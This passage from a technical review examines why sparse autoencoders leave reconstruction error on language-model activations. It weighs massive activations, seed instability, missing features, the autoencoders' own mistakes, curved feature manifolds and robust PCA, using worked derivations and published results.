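PC1 can still increase the error in other directions by using up latents. On tokens with very large activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen SAEs were partly aligned with PC1, leaving hardly any for the rest of the activation. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, point out that when the number of active latents is fixed, each one that switches on forces another off. In Qwen, these tokens are 1.9 per cent of the total but account for about a quarter of the squared error outside PC1. In GPT-2 their error is below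 average, so the effect varies between models.

The dominance factor is also larger when the texts are shorter. First tokens made up more than 1 per cent of Delisle and Tan's data because they used short passages. For a published SAE for Pythia-160M, the ratio of the two FVUs was 8.1 with texts of 128 tokens, 3.0 with 512 and 1.5 with 2,049. Variance from rare extreme values is nearly proportional to how often they occur, so texts of 2,049 tokens would reduce PC1's share in GPT-2 from 97 to roughly 55 per cent and the factor from 32 to about 2. In Qwen, PC1's share is so high that the factor would remain large even with long texts.

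Most published SAEs avoid the problem through preprocessing. Median ratios were between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope (a similar release for Llama 3.1 8B) and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. Ratios were higher in the middle layers of the two Gemma 2 models, at 1.25 and 1.56. Gemma Scope 2, made for the newer Gemma 3 models, had a median of 2.1. The effect of normalisation is clearest in OpenAI's SAEs, for which Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length, preventing the first token from outweighing the others. For the same SAE, the ratio was 1.03 on these scaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones.

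Leaving out the extreme tokens also works, but it hides the SAEs' failure on those tokens. Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, removed activations with very large norms from its training data. Evaluated on all tokens, its SAEs had a median ratio of 99. Excluding about 0.8 per cent of the tokens lowered the ratio at early and middle layers to about 1.03. For one SAE at layer 18, the exclusion lowered the FVU outside PC1 from 20.8, which is far worse than always outputting the mean, to 0.34.

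An error that is small relative to a huge activation can also harm the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues found that first tokens had the lowest normalised reconstruction error, yet replacing them with their reconstructions harmed predictions more than doing so at other positions. So although very little of the measured error lies along PC1, FVU can understate how much that error affects the model's predictions.

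### Disagreement between seeds beyond PC1

Massive activations explain only part of the disagreement between SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximise average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their latents on Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents each, and 30 per cent on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each. Across nine Pythia SAEs with different starting weights, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

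These SAEs reconstructed the output of a single feedforward block, not the residual stream, so PC1 of the residual stream cannot be the general cause. Even when Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with PC1 removed, only 44 to 68 per cent of all latents matched. Agreement also depended on the sparsity objective. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs at similar sparsity, and TopK SAEs agreed less as $k$ or the dictionary grew. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful decomposition of the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

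According to the team behind Gemma Scope, all of its SAEs started from the same random seed, so comparisons between its layers may overstate how much the layers agree. This could affect Sun, Stolfo and colleagues' finding that a dense subspace is stable across the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, though a high-variance subspace should depend less on the seed than individual latents do.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. Raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5 to 12 per cent. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had an unstable share below 1 per cent, but they explained less of the variance (83 per cent at an L0 of 62, against 89 per cent for TopK at an L0 of 64). The small penalty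 that Delisle and Tan added to TopK did not reduce the variance explained, so SAEs can be made more stable without becoming less accurate.

The two studies seem to disagree about how much unstable latents matter. In the 96 SAEs, switching off unstable latents had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when four times as many were switched off as stable ones. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs, the most important latents were unstable. The results probably differ because the activations in the larger study did not contain the first-token spike at full size. If they had, reconstructing PC1 alone would have explained about 97 per cent of the variance, more than any of that study's SAEs did. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive relationship between importance and reproducibility across the whole dictionary, although the tiles, which were among the most important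 latents, were an exception.

The unstable latents of different runs spanned largely the same subspace, as in the paper's synthetic model. But the low-rank features in that model lay in a plane, while the real subspace had an effective dimension of at least 450, or 59 to 65 per cent of the activation's 768 dimensions. That is smaller than the 80 per cent for stable latents, but it isn't low-rank in the sense that robust PCA requires.

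The subspace test can help distinguish a tiled direction from a component with several real dimensions. Different runs should recover the whole subspace of a real component, whereas tiles need to share only PC1 across runs because their other parts are arbitrary. For the 141 latents most clearly aligned with PC1 in one Qwen SAE, the average overlap with the corresponding subspace in other runs was 0.36, well above the 0.04 expected for random subspaces but far below the 1 for identical ones.

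### PC1 is real, and Gemma shows little of the problem

None of this makes PC1 itself an artefact. In versions of Pythia-160M with random weights, PC1 never had more than about 5 per cent of the variance at any layer, so the model acquired its dominant direction in training. Trained models also depend on PC1. The mean replacement that did so much damage along PC1 in Qwen had almost no effect along PC2 or random directions. Delisle and Tan also removed the PC1 part from the output of a single early feedforward block in Llama 3.1 8B, which raised cross-entropy from 2.6 to 10.9. Restoring PC1 at the middle layer hardly helped, as one would expect if the layers in between need the massive activations for their attention sinks.

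The artefact lies in how SAEs split PC1 among latents and how FVU weights it. PC1 is real and the model needs it, but it is a poor example of dense information about the text. It holds mostly a constant that the model's attention relies on, and little about the text's meaning. On the four text classification tasks mentioned earlier, classifiers that saw only PC1 averaged 38 to 40 per cent accuracy, not far above guessing, against 79 to 86 per cent with the full activations.

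The sceptical argument is weakest for Gemma 2, the source of most of the evidence for a richer dense component. In both Gemma models, the top 50 latents recurred more often than the rest under every sparsity objective. The Gemma 2 2B SAE also had two latents closely aligned with PC1, which fits the opposed pair that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues describe. But PC1 accounted for 78 per cent of the variance mainly because of the special token that marks the start of a text. Without that token, the share was 9 per cent.

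The sceptical argument also applies more strongly at some Gemma layers than at others. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues ran their retraining experiment at layer 25. At layer 22, the nearest layer that Delisle and Tan tested, the Gemma Scope ratio of 1.04 implies that PC1 had only about 4 per cent of the variance once start tokens were excluded. Massive activations are therefore an unlikely source of the 100 or so dense latents at layer 25. The argument applies more strongly to the rank-24 component of Deng and colleagues, because that component comes from layer 12, where the same calculation gives PC1 about 20 per cent of the variance, and it overlaps heavily with outlier coordinates. Findings from Gemma may also not apply to models like Qwen 2.5 7B, where anyone counting dense latents would first have to exclude about 100 that share a single direction.

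## The case that the leftover error is mostly missing features and the autoencoder's own mistakes

Dense latents and PC1 are in the part of an activation that SAEs reconstruct. Delisle and Tan found almost none of the reconstruction error along PC1, so the error must be mostly something else. It may be noise or some other diffuse structure that no sparse dictionary could capture. A simpler explanation is that dictionaries are too small to include every feature, and that SAEs represent the included features inaccurately.

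### The constant term in SAE scaling laws

The suspicion of noise comes from how the error falls as SAEs grow. If a wider SAE simply learned more features, the error might follow a power law in the number of latents $n$ and approach zero. Gao and colleagues found that their fits improved substantially when they added a constant to the power law. For GPT-4, they fitted the error to $n$ and the number of active latents $k$ together:

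$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln n \,-\, 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}$$

$L$ is the squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the mean, so it is an FVU. The right-hand term doesn't depend on $n$, and is about 0.20 when $k$ is 32 and 0.18 when $k$ is 128. With 16 million latents and $k = 32$, the left-hand term is about 0.10. On this fit, an SAE of that size leaves about 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, and two thirds of that would remain no matter how many latents were added. Halving the other third would take about 70 times as many latents.

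Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant. They suggested that activations contain other structure besides sparse features, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. To see the effect of noise, they also trained SAEs on Gaussian data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that the error scaled as width to the power −0.04 on Gaussian data and −0.26 on GPT-2 activations, so doubling the dictionary cut the error by about 3 per cent on noise and 16 per cent on real activations. A mixture of sparse features and noise would give a curve that falls and then flattens, as the measured one does.

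This shows that noise would be enough to explain the flattening, but not that activations contain it. Any error that changes little as the dictionary grows would have the same effect, including mistakes an SAE makes on features it has already learned. The constant is also an extrapolation. If it comes from Gaussian noise, it isn't constant, because the error on noise keeps falling very slowly.

Some independent evidence suggests that models' representations contain noise. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) compared how language models and text embedding models represent common English words. The models agreed more about frequent words, and the pattern suggested noise proportional to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is the word's frequency. A word that is four times as rare would have twice as much noise. Errors in estimates from a limited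 sample shrink with sample size in the same way, so the noise may be left over from training on finite data. However, rare words also tend to involve rare features, which SAEs learn last, so missing features would also make SAEs reconstruct rare words badly. The study also measured agreement between models rather than SAE error.

### Three sources of error

Engels and colleagues turned these possibilities into a model of the error. They start from their description of an activation as a sparse sum of features plus $\text{Dense}(x)$, and assume that an SAE with $m$ latents learns the $m$ most common features. The SAE gets their strengths and directions slightly wrong, giving $\hat{w}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ instead of $w_i$ and $y_i$. Subtracting the reconstruction from the activation leaves

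$$x - \hat{x} = \text{Dense}(x) + \sum_{i \le m}\big(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\big) + \sum_{i > m} w_i y_i$$

The middle sum is the error the SAE introduces, and the last sum contains the features it hasn't learned. Suppose an activation combines a feature for French with strength 5, a feature for legal text with strength 3, and a little noise. If an SAE gives the French feature a strength of 4.5 and has no latent for legal text, the leftover error is the 0.5 that the SAE introduced along the French direction, plus the whole legal feature and the noise.

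In this model, $\text{Dense}(x)$ ends up in the error by assumption, because it is diffuse rather than low-rank and an SAE limited to a few active latents can't learn it. So we can't learn much about the size of $\text{Dense}(x)$ from evidence about dense latents or a rank-24 path.

As the dictionary grows, the sum of missing features should shrink, while the dense term should stay the same. The introduced error could grow or shrink, but Engels and colleagues suppose that it stays roughly constant too. If missing features were the whole error and their frequencies followed a power law, the error would also follow a power law, with no constant term. So if the constant is real, it must come from dense structure, from the SAE's own mistakes or from both.

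### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tried to estimate the terms by testing how well a linear function of the activation predicts the error. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each. They discarded the first 200 positions of each passage, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. This also removed the extreme values at the first token. They fitted the linear functions on 150,000 of the remaining 247,000 or so activations and tested them on the rest.

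Their first target was the squared length of the error. Suppose that the error is a sum of two missing features in perpendicular directions, one with strength 3 whenever it is active and the other with strength 4. The vector $a = (3, 4)$ then predicts the squared length perfectly:

| Active features | Error | $a \cdot \text{error}$ | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (3, 0) | 9 | 9 |
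| Second only | (0, 4) | 16 | 16 |
| Both | (3, 4) | 25 | 25 |

By contrast, the squared length of Gaussian noise of a constant size has no linear relation to the activation, because reversing the noise's sign reverses any linear prediction but leaves the squared length unchanged.

In the real models, linear functions of the activation explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the squared length of the error, although the figure was lower in the first few layers and fell steeply in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the activation's length, did much worse except in the earliest layers. Engels and colleagues take this as a sign that the error consists mostly of sparse features that the SAE hasn't learned.

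That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The size of the error may depend on the kind of text the token comes from, which the activation certainly encodes. If SAEs reconstruct computer code worse than prose, a linear function that distinguishes code from prose will predict the size of the error, whether the error consists of missing features, noise or the autoencoder's mistakes.

They also tried to predict the error vector itself, using a matrix $B$ chosen to make $Bx$ as close as possible to $x - \hat{x}$. The linear error is $Bx$, and the nonlinear error is the rest. $B$ explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, averaged over its coordinates, and explained less for wider SAEs and for SAEs with a higher L0.

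$B$ was predicting more than shrinkage, although the Gemma SAEs' reconstructions were about 10 per cent shorter than the activations. If $B$ had only been correcting for shrinkage, the linear error would have pointed almost exactly along the activation, but the cosine between the two was only about 0.5.

The linear error includes any direction that the SAE leaves out and that doesn't overlap with what it has learned, whether that direction is a missing sparse feature or a weak dense one. If we replaced the SAE with PCA and dropped the components with the least variance, the error would be an exact linear function of the activation, even if those components contained nothing sparse. Engels and colleagues expect the linear error to contain both missing features and $\text{Dense}(x)$, and they suggest adding a low-rank dense path to SAEs to capture some of it.

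The best evidence that much of the linear error consists of missing features is that wider SAEs had less of it at fixed L0 in the middle layers of both Gemma models, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as a share of the activation's variance. The same was true token by token in a sample of 100 tokens. At other layers, the nonlinear error decreased somewhat with width. It also decreased when more latents could be active.

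Different SAEs also have high error on the same tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well, though less well as the difference in width grew. Engels and colleagues suggest this is because $\text{Dense}(x)$ and the introduced error already make up most of the error at 16,000 latents, so widening the dictionary changes little. A simpler possibility is that some tokens involve so many rare features that both SAEs miss most of them.

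### A rough estimate of the dense part

If the linear error contains the missing features and the dense part, and the nonlinear error contains only the SAE's mistakes, one can estimate the dense part by extrapolating the linear error to an infinitely wide SAE. Such an SAE would miss no features, so its linear error would be just $\text{Dense}(x)$.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at an L0 of about 60, the fitted law was

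$$\text{FVU}(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

This gives an unexplained fraction of variance of 0.31 for 16,000 latents, 0.22 for a million, and 0.19 in the limit of infinitely many. In one of the SAEs with 16,000 latents, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal, so the nonlinear error was about 0.16. If the nonlinear error stays at that level as the number of latents grows, the dense part is 0.19 minus 0.16, or about 3 per cent of the variance of the activations. At 16,000 latents, missing features would then account for 12 or 13 per cent of the variance, and the SAE's mistakes for about 16 per cent.

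These numbers are rough, because the dense part is a small difference between two uncertain estimates. There is also a more basic problem with treating the nonlinear error as the SAE's mistakes. Suppose that noise makes up a share $q$ of the variance in every direction, and that an SAE reconstructs everything else perfectly. The error is then exactly the noise. But a linear function of the activation can't separate the noise from the signal that shares its directions. The best prediction of the noise is $qx$, which explains only a share $q$ of its variance. The FVU of $q$ therefore divides as

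$$q = \underbrace{q^2}_{\text{linear}} + \underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

With $q = 0.19$, the linear part is 0.04 and the nonlinear part is 0.15. These values nearly match what the measurements imply for an infinitely wide SAE, but in this example the whole error is dense and the SAE makes no mistakes. The constant nonlinear error is therefore compatible with very different amounts of noise.

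Real noise may be easier to identify if it is relatively strong in directions where the activations otherwise vary little. When Engels and colleagues added noise to the activations in synthetic checks, it mostly affected their estimate of the dense part, as intended. They present their account of what the linear and nonlinear errors contain as a hypothesis, and note that some of the nonlinear error could be dense.

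By the same calculation, if the missing features were spread over the same directions as the rest of the activation, an SAE that missed 31 per cent of the variance would have an error that was 31 per cent linearly predictable. The measured figure is about half, so the SAE seems to miss some directions much more than others. The directions it misses most could belong to rare features, or they could be weak dense directions.

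### Testing the linear and nonlinear errors separately

Engels and colleagues ran several tests to see whether the linear and nonlinear errors differ in kind. They took the Gemma 2 9B SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each error. The SAE trained on the linear error had an FVU of about 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear error about 0.59. A language model also described 1,000 randomly chosen latents from each new SAE, and its descriptions were about 5 percentage points more accurate for the linear error.

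Both differences are in the direction we would expect if the linear error contained more unlearned features, but they are small. An SAE can explain 41 per cent of the nonlinear error, so that error contains a good deal of sparse structure. The structure could still come from the first SAE's mistakes, because mistakes can be sparse. If an SAE gets the strengths of 60 active latents wrong, the resulting error lies along only those 60 directions, which a second SAE could learn.

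The squared length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation than the linear error's. This would be expected if the nonlinear error contained fewer missing features, but also if it were noise.

Engels and colleagues also tested how much each error affects the language model's predictions. They replaced activations with their reconstructions, then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error. Each reduced the damage to next-token predictions roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have helped slightly more for its size. So the nonlinear error does affect what the later layers compute, whatever it contains.

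If the nonlinear error came from the encoder choosing the wrong latents or strengths, a better encoder should reduce it. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), a paper on vision models, uses the term "amortization gap" for the difference between the code that a simple encoder returns and the best sparse code for the same dictionary. Engels and colleagues tested for such a gap by replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches for a good sparse code separately for each activation. They kept the dictionary fixed and allowed as many active latents on each token as the encoder had used.

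Gradient pursuit reduced the total FVU by only 3 to 5 per cent, and the nonlinear error hardly changed. Engels and colleagues suggest that the reduction came from correcting easy linear errors such as shrinkage. Poor encoding therefore seems to explain little of the nonlinear error, although gradient pursuit is greedy and can also miss the best code. The remaining possible causes are inaccurate dictionary directions, too strict a limit on active latents, and something in the activation that no dictionary represents sparsely.

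They had somewhat more success with information from earlier in the model. An activation at layer 20 is the sum of the previous layer's activation, the output of one attention block and the output of one feedforward block. SAE reconstructions of these three parts each predicted between 4 and 14 per cent of the nonlinear error, and most of the error remained unexplained. Some of what the SAE loses at one layer can therefore be recovered from sparse descriptions of these parts, which would be surprising if the nonlinear error were pure noise.

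### Evidence for missing features

The most direct test for missing features is to add them. Patrick Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a large SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Latents that didn't resemble any in the smaller SAE improved its reconstructions, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that adding all of them cut the squared error by about 10 per cent. The smaller SAE had clearly missed something real, but the improvement was modest, and the test only covers features that the larger SAE had learned.

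Narrowing the data has a similar effect to widening the dictionary, because the same number of latents has fewer features to represent. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text and repeated the analysis of linear and nonlinear error. Compared with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, the clinical ones left a smaller error, less of which was linearly predictable. One would expect this if much of the linear error in a general-purpose SAE consists of features it had too few latents to represent. But a narrow body of text may also produce simpler activations, which would be easier to reconstruct for that reason alone.

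This study used one of the models that Engels and colleagues had already examined. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026) still uses the original measurements from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to describe linear and nonlinear error. How the error divides between the two in newer models is largely an open question.

Missing features and introduced errors are also harder to separate than the formula implies, because missing one feature can distort the latent for another and so produce both kinds of error. Suppose an SAE has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, which are a tenth of the dogs in the text. If the latent has the same strength on every dog, the squared error is smallest when its direction includes a tenth of the labrador direction. The SAE then misses nine tenths of the labrador feature on labradors and wrongly adds a tenth of it on dogs of other breeds.

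Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a general version of this for an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty and no encoder to limit it. The best dictionary can leave a feature entirely in the error only if that feature varies enough while each existing latent is off. A feature that occurs only with a learned one, as labradors occur only with dogs, fails this condition, so the learned latent has to absorb part of it. A larger sparsity penalty loosens the condition, so more features can stay in the error.

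Dorrell then used the condition to check SAEs trained on GPT-2's activations on ordinary web text. On computer code, some latents violated the condition, most clearly those that responded to the spaces used for indentation. The SAEs had left structure in the error that would have been worth learning if they had been trained on code. Part of the error therefore comes from a mismatch between the training text and the test text.

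### Mistakes on data with no dense part

Tests on artificial data can show how much error an SAE leaves when the data has no dense part. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a test by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who built data from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each data point was a sparse sum of these directions. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity, so in principle they could have reconstructed everything.

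BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance when all the features were equally common, and three of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. When a few features were common and most were rare, the SAEs explained 71 per cent and found 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. In both cases the SAEs left about 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, as much as many SAEs trained on real activations do, although the data contained no dense component.

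This experiment is the best evidence that SAEs can produce a large error by themselves. The design of the SAE mattered a great deal. When the features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions, while Matryoshka SAEs recovered 0.03 per cent. But 32 random features for every dimension is extremely crowded, and the features in a language model are neither random nor independent. The experiment shows that a large error can arise without dense structure, but it doesn't rule out dense structure in language models.

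*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used artificial data to locate the mistakes. It kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs but replaced their encoders with a standard sparse-coding algorithm. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, the results improved somewhat but stayed far below what the same algorithm achieved with the true dictionary. Correcting the lengths of the learned directions made no difference, so the problem was where they pointed. This agrees with the small benefit Engels and colleagues got from gradient pursuit, since a better way of choosing among directions can't repair much if the directions are wrong.

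Some mistakes come from how SAEs compute the strengths of their latents. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about large dictionaries, a more flexible activation function gives a lower reconstruction error than a simple threshold. The error this change removes can't have been dense structure or missing features, since the language model's activations and the number of latents stay the same.

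### Features that lie on curves

The discussion so far has assumed that each feature has a single direction. Some properties have a more complicated shape, and an SAE might not reconstruct them exactly because each of its latents represents only a straight line. In separate work from 2024, Joshua Engels and other collaborators found that language models represent the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. Researchers call such shapes feature manifolds.

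An SAE can represent a circle in two ways. It can use four latents, a pair of opposite directions for each of the plane's two axes, and reconstruct every point exactly with at most two of them active. Or it can spread many latents around the circle and use only the nearest one. With eight evenly spaced latents, the second method leaves about 5 per cent of the squared length unexplained, and with 16 it leaves about 1.3 per cent. With eight latents, a linear function of the point's position would predict only 5 per cent of the error, because the error changes sign each time the point passes a latent. Almost all the error from a curved feature would therefore count as nonlinear error, along with the SAE's other mistakes.

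Neither solution leaves an error that persists as the dictionary grows. The concern is rather that the second one uses up latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and leaves a loss $L_i(n_i)$ when it gets $n_i$ latents, the SAE minimises

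$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

They assume that $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature is proportional to $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, additional latents on a common feature soon stop being useful, and the number of features the SAE learns grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, it pays to keep adding latents to common features. The number of features learned then grows only as

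$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, doubling the dictionary lets the SAE learn about 60 per cent more features instead of 100 per cent more. In one simulation, a single curved feature took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them learned only 3 million features. On this account, curved features cause error indirectly, by keeping rarer features out of the dictionary.

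Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real features. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points on the surface of a sphere with six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, and the SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents. When the feature's strength also varied, so that points lay at different distances from the centre, adding latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. The SAEs had learned latents in opposite pairs, like the four for the circle. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength the more realistic case and the best argument that manifolds may not be a problem.

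Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, the firing rates of latents fell as rank to the power −0.74 and −0.57, from which they infer an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured rates, taken literally, would make $\alpha$ negative and manifolds harmless. Firing rates of latents are only a loose guide to the frequencies of features, so the data don't settle the question. The directions of the latents are some evidence against crowding. If thousands of latents were packed onto one small shape, many would have nearly identical directions, but few latents in Gemma Scope SAEs do.

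In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B to see how they represent curved features, such as temperature, colour, age and the day of the week. For each feature, they selected latents one at a time to explain as much of its shape as possible. The SAEs needed far more latents than the shape had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that responded to the last digit, firing once every ten years, and others that responded to the decade.

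Unlike Michaud and colleagues' more realistic toy examples, these SAEs did not settle on a small set of latents for each shape. But Bhalla and colleagues found that the latents together still preserved the shape, and they analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. Their results show that SAEs describe curved features wastefully and confusingly, but don't measure how much of the reconstruction error this causes. If covering curves more finely were a major way for wider SAEs to improve, the nonlinear error should fall as the dictionary grows, but it barely falls in the middle layers of Gemma.

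### Whether the errors are unusually harmful

In 2024 the researcher Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction does more damage than adding a random vector of the same length as the error. He called SAE errors "pathological". The result seemed to show that the error isn't harmless noise and that SAEs systematically lose something the model needs.

Engels and colleagues describe two follow-up studies that replaced the random vector with one pointing along the difference between two randomly chosen activations. SAE errors were no more harmful than these new vectors. A likely reason is that a random vector points mostly in directions the model hardly uses, whereas the difference between two real activations lies in directions that distinguish one text from another. The original comparison mainly showed that models tolerate unnatural changes well.

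The errors do matter to the model, though they aren't especially destructive for their size. Samuel Marks and colleagues traced how Pythia-70M makes subjects and verbs agree, using SAE latents together with the reconstruction errors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Removing errors made up of missing features and inaccurate feature strengths would have this effect, because those errors would lie along directions the model uses. Removing a dense component along the same directions would have it too, so the disruption is weak evidence about what the errors contain.

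## Can a fit tell a dense component from many sparse features?

Removing the reconstruction error does not reveal what it consists of, so researchers have mostly fitted a linear map, a low-rank path or a set of principal components, and treated whatever the fit captures as dense. Deng and colleagues regard the subspace that their linear path captures as a dense component of the model. On the missing-feature view, the same subspace could hold many sparse features. Algebraically, purely sparse data can produce an equally good fit, so a good fit alone does not show that the subspace is a dense component.

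### A missing feature can look exactly like a dense direction

Suppose that an activation is a sum of features with perpendicular unit directions, $x = \sum_i w_i y_i$, and that an SAE reconstructs all of them perfectly except $y_m$, which its dictionary lacks. Because $y_m$ is perpendicular to every other direction, $y_m^\top x = w_m$, and so

$$x - \hat{x} = w_m y_m = (y_m y_m^\top)\,x$$

The error is an exact linear function of the activation, so regressing the error on the activation would give the matrix $y_m y_m^\top$ and explain 100 per cent of the error's variance. This follows from the definition of linear error alone and is not a published finding.

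Linear predictability can't establish that the error has a dense component, because a missing sparse feature can be predicted just as well. Suppose $y_m$ represents text in Welsh and fires on one token in 10,000 with strength 100. Its variance is almost exactly $100^2/10{,}000 = 1$. Now replace it with a dense direction $v$ that the SAE also lacks and that has the value 1 or −1 on every token. Its variance is also 1, and the error is $(vv^\top)x$. The fitted matrix has the same form in both cases, and the fit is perfect in both.

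The two cases have different histograms. Along $y_m$ the error is zero on 9,999 out of 10,000 tokens, while along $v$ it is never zero. Excess kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's variance comes from rare extreme values, is 0 for a Gaussian and about 10,000 for the Welsh feature. Plotting the values along a fitted direction would therefore reveal a single rare feature.

A histogram of the activations along a direction $v$ would not reveal many sparse features that each contribute a little. Suppose that about 60 of many thousands of features are active on each token, independently of each other, and that each has a small component along $v$, with the same size but a random sign. The sum of these components has an excess kurtosis of about 1/60, so its histogram looks almost Gaussian. A single variable that the model maintains on every token could have the same histogram.

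The result in this example is exact because the features are perpendicular. A linear map can still isolate a missing feature if the directions overlap but are linearly independent. When there are more features than dimensions, as in superposition, the directions can't all be independent, and some of the error from a missing feature becomes nonlinear. So a nonlinear error isn't good evidence of density either.

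Engels and colleagues measured the dense part using linear predictability together with an extrapolation to very wide SAEs, which separates it from missing features. They assume that none of the SAE's own error is linear, and point out that if some is, the method overestimates the dense part. For example, an SAE that made every reconstruction 10 per cent too short would leave an error of $0.1x$, which is perfectly linear and amounts to 1 per cent of the variance. That is about a third of the size of the whole dense part that the extrapolation gave for Gemma 2 9B, which was about 3 per cent of the variance.

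### Massive activations are sparse and low-rank at once

Sun and colleagues recorded massive activations in LLaMA2-13B on 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each. These activations occur in two coordinates and only at the first token of a text. Their values average −1,277.5 and −787.8 across texts, with standard deviations of 14.6 and 8.0.

These activations form a matrix with one row for each of the model's 5,120 coordinates and one column for each of the 409,600 tokens. The massive activations are extremely sparse, filling only 200 of about two billion entries. They are also nearly rank one, because the 100 columns that contain them are almost identical. A rank-one matrix reproduces all but about 0.01 per cent of their squared size. In the theory of robust PCA, a matrix that is both sparse and low-rank is the ambiguous case, so the data alone can't determine whether the massive activations belong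 to the low-rank part or the sparse part.

The method's settings then decide. The following calculation is again a derivation, and treats the massive activations in isolation from the rest of the matrix. With the standard weight, $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{409{,}600} = 1/640$, the two placements cost

$$\|L\|_* \approx \sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{1277.5^2 + 787.8^2} \approx 15{,}000, \qquad \lambda\|S\|_1 \approx \frac{100 \times 2065.3}{640} \approx 323$$

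Principal component pursuit would therefore put them into the sparse part, where their penalty is about 46 times smaller than in the low-rank part. Splitting them between the two parts would not reduce the penalty further.

Robust PCA treats the 200 massive activations as sparse, but ordinary PCA treats them as low-rank. If the texts are 128 tokens long, first tokens are one column in 128, and the massive activations contribute a variance of about 17,500. The other entries have a median magnitude of 0.4, which would give them a total variance of about 1,800 if they were Gaussian. The massive activations would then account for about 90 per cent of the variance and appear as the dominant direction in PCA. An SAE latent that represented them would not count as dense, however, because it would fire on only one token in 128.

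The cost calculation gives a general rule for how robust PCA would treat a single direction. Suppose that the direction has equal values in $c$ coordinates and is present on a share $q$ of the tokens, and that there are more tokens than coordinates. Its cost in $S$ divided by its cost in $L$ is $\sqrt{cq}$, so with the standard $\lambda$ it goes into the sparse part when

$$c\,q < 1$$

and into the low-rank part otherwise. A direction that involves all 5,120 coordinates on every token has $cq = 5{,}120$ and goes into $L$, as one would want. But a feature that involves all the coordinates and fires on only one token in 1,000 has $cq \approx 5$, and it goes into $L$ too. Robust PCA would count such a feature as sparse only if it fired on fewer than one token in 5,120. Halving $\lambda$ moves this limit to one in 1,280. In real activations the features interact and the rule holds only loosely,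 but it shows that robust PCA on raw activations would treat many ordinary SAE features as low-rank.

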